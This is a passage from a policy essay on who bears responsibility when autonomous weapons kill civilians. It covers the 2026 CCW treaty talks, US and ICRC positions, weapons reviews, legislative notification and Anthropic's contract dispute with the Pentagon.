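Accepting blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, as critics of Champagne and Tonkens's volunteer could point out, and it is easy to get someone to sign. Devitt warns against reducing grave decisions to ticking boxes. An advisor that only asked our commander to click "I accept" would give the army someone to blame without telling her anything she didn't already know.

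The screen could do better by showing the operator the information she lacked. It could have read "tested in desert only; error rate over farmland unknown; often confuses covered lorries with armour", and asked her to state why she was launching regardless. She might then have called off the mission. If she had gone ahead, she would have known the risk she was taking with other people's lives and could fairly be blamed for it, provided she was free to refuse. If her superiors had read the same screen and ordered the launch, they could fairly be blamed too.

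## Whether rules and treaties can reduce the ambiguity

An army can adopt safeguards in peacetime and drop them once it starts losing a war. Rules could make some precautions compulsory and specify in advance who is responsible when an army skips them. The law of war already does part of this, but governments disagree about whether it does enough. They have debated this mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

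### The case for leaving the law alone

The United States holds that the law of war already requires human judgment in telling civilians from combatants, weighing the harm to civilians and taking precautions. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the American argument that one fixed standard of control would fit some weapons badly. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city, and a rule strict enough for the munition could leave a base undefended. American delegates also argue that a fixed standard would handicap their forces against enemies who don't follow it.

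Russia's delegate took a similar position in September 2026, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He said human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

Existing law covers much of the truck case. A commander who launches the weapon over villages relying on a one-page summary may already have broken her duty to take precautions, and her state is already responsible for its army's actions. A new treaty would add little if nobody enforced it either.

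The American position still leaves it unclear who answers for a strike. It places accountability with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon, but doesn't divide it among them. Those groups include most of the people in the chain behind the truck, each of whom met the standard for their own job. Russia's version lets the army that launched the munition decide what kind of control was enough.

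### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Many states prefer a "two-tier" approach, which bans weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulates the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a July 2026 draft of this kind. The draft prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions.

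Under such a rule, the army arguably does wrong when it launches a munition over farmland after testing it only in a desert. Investigators could establish this by comparing where the munition was tested with where it was used, without having to prove what the commander wanted or explain why the software accepted a particular truck as a target. The state would be responsible for fielding a weapon that wasn't ready, even if the munition hit only tanks.

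The United States can reply that indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, and the ICRC itself describes the draft rule as putting that existing ban into practice. But the rule's detail would help, because SIPRI's question about how many errors make a weapon indiscriminate has no agreed answer, while it is fairly easy to establish whether anyone tested a weapon on the terrain where an army used it. The rule would still bind only states, so punishing the officials who ignored the testers' note would also require a criminal law.

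The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out autonomous attacks on civilian vehicles that an army is using temporarily. Our commander would have complied, because she ordered an attack on armour. But the restriction only limits the kinds of target people may assign to a weapon, so it would not have stopped the munition from misidentifying what it found.

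### Banning weapons that target people

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The ICRC also wants to ban those that target people. Its proposed text would prohibit weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" and those whose target profile represents people.

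The ICRC fears that autonomous weapons that match bodies to a profile would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that they would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may normally use lethal force only as a last resort, and these weapons cannot determine whether force is the last resort.

A flat ban would give the clearest answer about responsibility. Anyone who launched a banned weapon would know that it was forbidden, so the knowledge condition would rarely be in doubt, and nobody would need to calculate the weapon's error rate. Stop Killer Robots' other category, weapons beyond meaningful control, would revive the earlier argument about responsibility. The coalition's delegate told the CCW experts in March that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). Himmelreich and Wood would dispute how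 much control accountability requires.

The ban on targeting people would also have done nothing for the truck driver, since the munition was looking for vehicles.

| Position | The truck, hit by a munition tested only in a desert | A farmer, killed by a drone searching for soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough | The state is probably responsible. The commander's guilt depends on the court and on what she knew | The same uncertainties apply |
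| Prohibit some, regulate the rest | The launch is arguably a breach, whatever the munition hits | The launch is a breach if nobody could anticipate the drone's effects |
| Ban weapons that target people | The ban doesn't apply, because the target was a vehicle | The launch is a breach, however accurate the drone |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still let machines choose attacks in which people die, because a weapon that destroys a tank kills its crew. The best practical reason for treating vehicles differently is that an armoured vehicle usually looks different from a civilian one, while a man with a shovel may look much like a man with a rifle. But a software update could turn a drone that recognises vehicles into one that recognises people, and inspectors could not detect the change by looking at the airframe.

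### Precise about the weapon, vague about the people

Government experts worked on a common text for three years, with 30 days of formal meetings, and adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their mandate was to write "a set of elements" rather than a treaty, and they left open the legal nature of the instrument those elements were for.

The experts defined the weapons quite precisely. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day that the final definition depends on what a system can do. The experts had rejected proposals to base it on the designers' purpose, so a state could no longer avoid the definition by describing a weapon's intended purpose differently.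 As under the American directive, a system ordered to destroy "armoured vehicles" falls inside the definition, because the order names only a category.

States agreed on the human role by loosening the wording. The table compares the main formulas and illustrates how an army might defend launching the munition under each.

| Source of the wording | Wording | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Setting the area, time and target type was appropriate for this weapon |
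| Formula that many states backed in March 2026 | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" | In the context of an offensive, nobody could do more |
| US proposal, March 2026 | "good faith human judgement and care" | The commander honestly relied on the summary she received |
| July 2026 draft, as the ICRC describes it | "human judgement and control" | People judged the mission and controlled it by setting limits |
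| September 2026 report, as Turkey's delegate quoted it | "control and human judgment" | The munition stayed within its limits, and a human had chosen them |

The Lieber Institute reports that the US delegation rejected the term "human control" outright. The standard in the American proposal includes "good faith" and "care". Good faith is a state of mind, so a commander can meet that part of the standard while having no influence over what the munition does. Care is a stricter requirement, and a careful commander might have asked where the tests took place.

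The September wording, "control and human judgment", differs from the July draft mainly in word order. In a statement during the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the experts to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but in the September wording it modifies only "judgment". The phrase "human control", which the United States had rejected, no longer appears, though a government that wants human control can still read it into the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgment, which is such a reading.

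On the last day, Turkey's delegate said her government understood the references to control and human judgment to set no legal standard beyond existing law, and not to require constant direct control. She said that where the text uses "must", it reflects duties a state already has, and applies only as far as that state has them. A week later, Austria's delegate told the other states that humans must always remain in control. Both governments had joined the consensus. If an army launched the munition in our example, the two governments could cite the same sentence and disagree about whether the launch complied.

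In den Bosch sometimes dealt with a disagreement by deleting the disputed paragraph. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, records his explanation for one such deletion. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened existing duties, so he cut the paragraph and left the matter for possible later negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion. According to Austria, the paragraph covered manufacturing, among other things.

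Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had wanted to keep those last four requirements because they helped to implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

By In den Bosch's account, the remaining requirement is that the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances *can* be understood. He chose "can be" over "are" because actual understanding is "difficult to ensure". An army could therefore claim to meet the requirement even if no one understood the weapon. For example, if no one had paid for trials of a munition over farmland, its behavior there would still count as something the testers could have understood.

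Vague wording is sometimes necessary. The law of war already relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and no list of cases could replace them. Britain's delegate expected lawyers and engineers to go on working out what the principles mean. But such words acquire a meaning only when somebody applies them to real strikes and publishes the result, and armies keep most of the evidence secret. The subtitle of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is "Consensus Without Agreement?", which suggests that states may accept the same wording without agreeing on what it means.

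### Two more years of talks

The experts' text went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. The proposal failed, according to an AP report carried by WFTV.

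Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the states chose another verb, reported in English as "develop" or "elaborate". The group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, Anews reports. A binding protocol is one possibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

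This is some progress, because the states have committed to producing a document as well as discussing one. But the wording is ambiguous, as it was in the September text, because governments that want a treaty and governments that want a list of good practices can both support an "instrument". That ambiguity may help explain why the ICRC could cite 163 states in support of a UN General Assembly committee's October call to negotiate an instrument, more than twice the number that Human Rights Watch had counted in favour of binding rules.

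States that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW so that no opponent could veto it, though Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Governments also went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out some of the armies most likely to use them. It could still oblige its members to prosecute their own commanders, and might make it harder for members to supply parts or bases to allies that hadn't joined.

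### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Until at least 2028, the rules that might stop a commander from launching an untested munition are mostly national. The oldest is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which has never ratified the protocol, does legal reviews under its own policy.

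A review happens early enough to prevent a death, and it records who made the judgment. If the reviewers had read the testers' note, they could have approved the munition for deserts only. They could also have asked for the error rate on covered lorries, which no single person in the chain had a duty to find out.

The weakness is that the state examines its own weapon, usually in secret. Malik and colleagues point out that no state has published a review of an AI-driven cyber weapon. A review also assesses a type of weapon and its expected uses, so it may not cover an army's decision to move the munition to another continent two years later. And if developers retrain the classifier after the review, the lawyers have approved software that is no longer in use. A rule could fix both problems by making approval lapse whenever the terrain or the software changes in a way that might affect whom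 the weapon hits.

The September text includes reviews, but Turkey stated for the record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. Its delegate added that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Without access to these, outsiders cannot easily check whether a review was done well.

### The American directive and what may replace it

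The Pentagon's 2023 directive goes further than Article 36 in some ways, requiring rigorous software checks and realistic tests in relevant environments as well as a legal review. These requirements would have covered the truck if officials had counted farmland as a relevant environment.

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". A munition can therefore comply even if the commander who launches it exercises little judgment. Other rules govern whether she does. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the phrase means that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon when necessary. That interpretation seems generous, since the directive also covers weapons that attack without further intervention, and does not ban them.

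The word "appropriate" sensibly lets the department ask more of a commander operating over a city than of a crew under missile attack, but it also lets the department decide afterwards that whatever the commander did was appropriate. The Lieber Institute's article is sympathetic to the flexible standard but warns that it could become a formality in a long war, and suggests minimum procedures for review and tighter control over high-risk functions. A rule that operators view an unlabelled picture for at least 20 seconds, for example, would be easy to check in a log.

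The targeting doctrine of April 2026 moves in a different direction, since it foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor. NDTV reports that it also warns against relying too much on AI and acknowledges the need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. It makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area.

Together, these passages hold the commander just as responsible while giving her less to do. That is defensible if she has chosen the limits and knows the error rates, as a ship's captain answers for a crew she has trained. If she merely monitors more attacks than she can follow, the doctrine sets her up to take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

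The White House might have supplied the missing guidelines. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that the president had told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. The 90-day deadline for a new policy on autonomous weapons fell at about the time the experts in Geneva were finishing their text, but no updated directive appears to have become public by early December. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" may therefore have been kept, redefined or dropped.

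Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use the weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for choosing its first commander. The mission statement she quotes is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Responsibility by role requires a post whose holder must check that tests match the terrain and can refuse a launch. A single headquarters could be a natural home for that post, but the reported plans do not include one.

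A directive also gives people outside the department no rights they can enforce in court. The driver's family could not sue the army for ignoring it. The department can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### Telling the legislature

A law that obliges the government to inform legislators would at least put the decision on record outside the army. Malik and colleagues propose such a duty for autonomous cyber weapons that attack without human approval of each action. Within 72 hours of authorising an offensive use that might affect civilian infrastructure, the government would have to tell a legislative committee cleared to see secrets:

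- that an internal review had established who configured the system and who commanded its use;
- that someone had weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage; and
- what the targets were and what side effects were foreseeable.

The committee could then question the reviewers in private and publish a redacted summary. Malik and colleagues rely on the questioning because a written assurance is easy to invent, whereas several people would struggle to keep a false story consistent. They acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this idea.

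They also examined committees in six democracies and found that at most one, in the United States, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that let committees see secret material often exclude current operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all. Britain's may consider one only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is not part of an ongoing operation, so the prime minister can veto scrutiny of the government. Canada, which they discuss separately, offers a better model. A minister there can delay a review that would harm an ongoing activity, but must give reasons, and the review can proceed once the activity ends.

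Even in the United States, the reporting rules are uneven. The Pentagon must notify congressional committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, which mainly means an operation to kill or capture specific individuals. It need only brief them quarterly on offensive cyber operations. Sending a munition to find armoured vehicles would fit neither category well, because it targets no specific individual and isn't a cyber operation.

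Extending the proposal to such munitions would need some care, because an army that launches hundreds a week cannot usefully send a committee a notice for each one. It could instead report each decision to use a type of munition in a given area, along with the terrain it was tested on and the error rate that officials accepted. The committee could then see, perhaps before the first launch, that a munition tested in desert was to be used over farmland. It would not learn why the munition chose the truck, but officials could no longer say that nobody had told them to compare the two terrains.

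If the duty began only after an internal finding, a government could still avoid it by never making the finding. Malik and colleagues would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation. They exclude purely defensive tools, which gives governments an incentive to classify more weapons as defensive.

### Whether a supplier can set limits

Companies can also try to impose limits through their contracts. In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which leaves room for it to agree later.

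Hegseth responded in March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on one of them. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it, and had no "articulable basis" for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also blocked the president's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from dealing with it.

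On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as a risk after its refusal, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges took seriously Hegseth's fear that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

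Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, though the judges disagree about the government's motives. Neither ruling forces Anthropic to drop its terms. Together they suggest that a supplier is free to refuse but may lose its military business for doing so, and that the government cannot use every power it has to punish the supplier for its opinions. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a loss few smaller companies could afford.

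A limit set by one company also binds only that company. Hours after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon. The Lieber Institute reports that this agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. If the contract only follows Pentagon policy, its limits could change when the policy does. Anthropic's refusal did not cover all military work either, since the Pentagon used its tools in operations against Iran.

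A fair objection to letting companies set rules for weapons is that voters can't remove a chief executive the way they can remove a government that sets bad rules. This is a stronger argument for legislation than for unlimited use, because "any lawful use" restricts very little while the law on autonomous weapons is unsettled.

The dispute may matter more for the statements it put on record. If a supplier has publicly warned that its product is too unreliable for a purpose, any official who later uses it for that purpose has a weaker excuse. The government's lawyers told Judge Lin that the department had to be able to trust its supplier because AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that it cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. But a weapons review depends on that same evaluation, and a department that cannot do it is poorly placed to tell a commander what risk she is taking. The problem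 may be less severe for a munition's classifier, which is much smaller than Claude.

### Which measure addresses which problem

Several of these measures don't require a treaty. A government could order terrain-specific tests and independent access to logs now, and the tests would help the truck driver more than any wording agreed in Geneva so far.

| Source of ambiguity | Measure that addresses it | Position in December 2026 | What it leaves open |
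|---|---|---|---|
| The commander chooses a category and the machine chooses the victim | Binding limits on area, duration and type of target | Armies set their own limits | Mistakes inside the limits |
| Nobody knows the error rate on this terrain | Weapons reviews that lapse when the terrain or software changes; a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects | Reviews exist but are mostly secret; the experts' text is not binding | How much error is acceptable |
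| Knowledge is divided among many people | A named post with the duty to combine it and the power to refuse use | Proposed by scholars | Whether its holder would dare to refuse |
| The supervisor defers to the machine or has no time | Minimum review times and a judgment before the label appears | Left to "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Attacks too fast for any review |
| The weapon cannot recognise surrender or civilian status | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | The ICRC and campaigners want it; the July draft lacked it | People inside vehicles |
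| Nobody outside the army can tell who decided | Logs open to independent investigators; notice to a legislature | Few committees could lawfully receive notice | Why a classifier accepted a particular object |
| A court cannot punish recklessness | A clear offence of recklessly attacking civilians | Depends on the court | Harm that nobody could foresee |
| Nobody is at fault, but a civilian is dead | War torts or other no-fault compensation | Would need states' consent | Blame, which may not be due |
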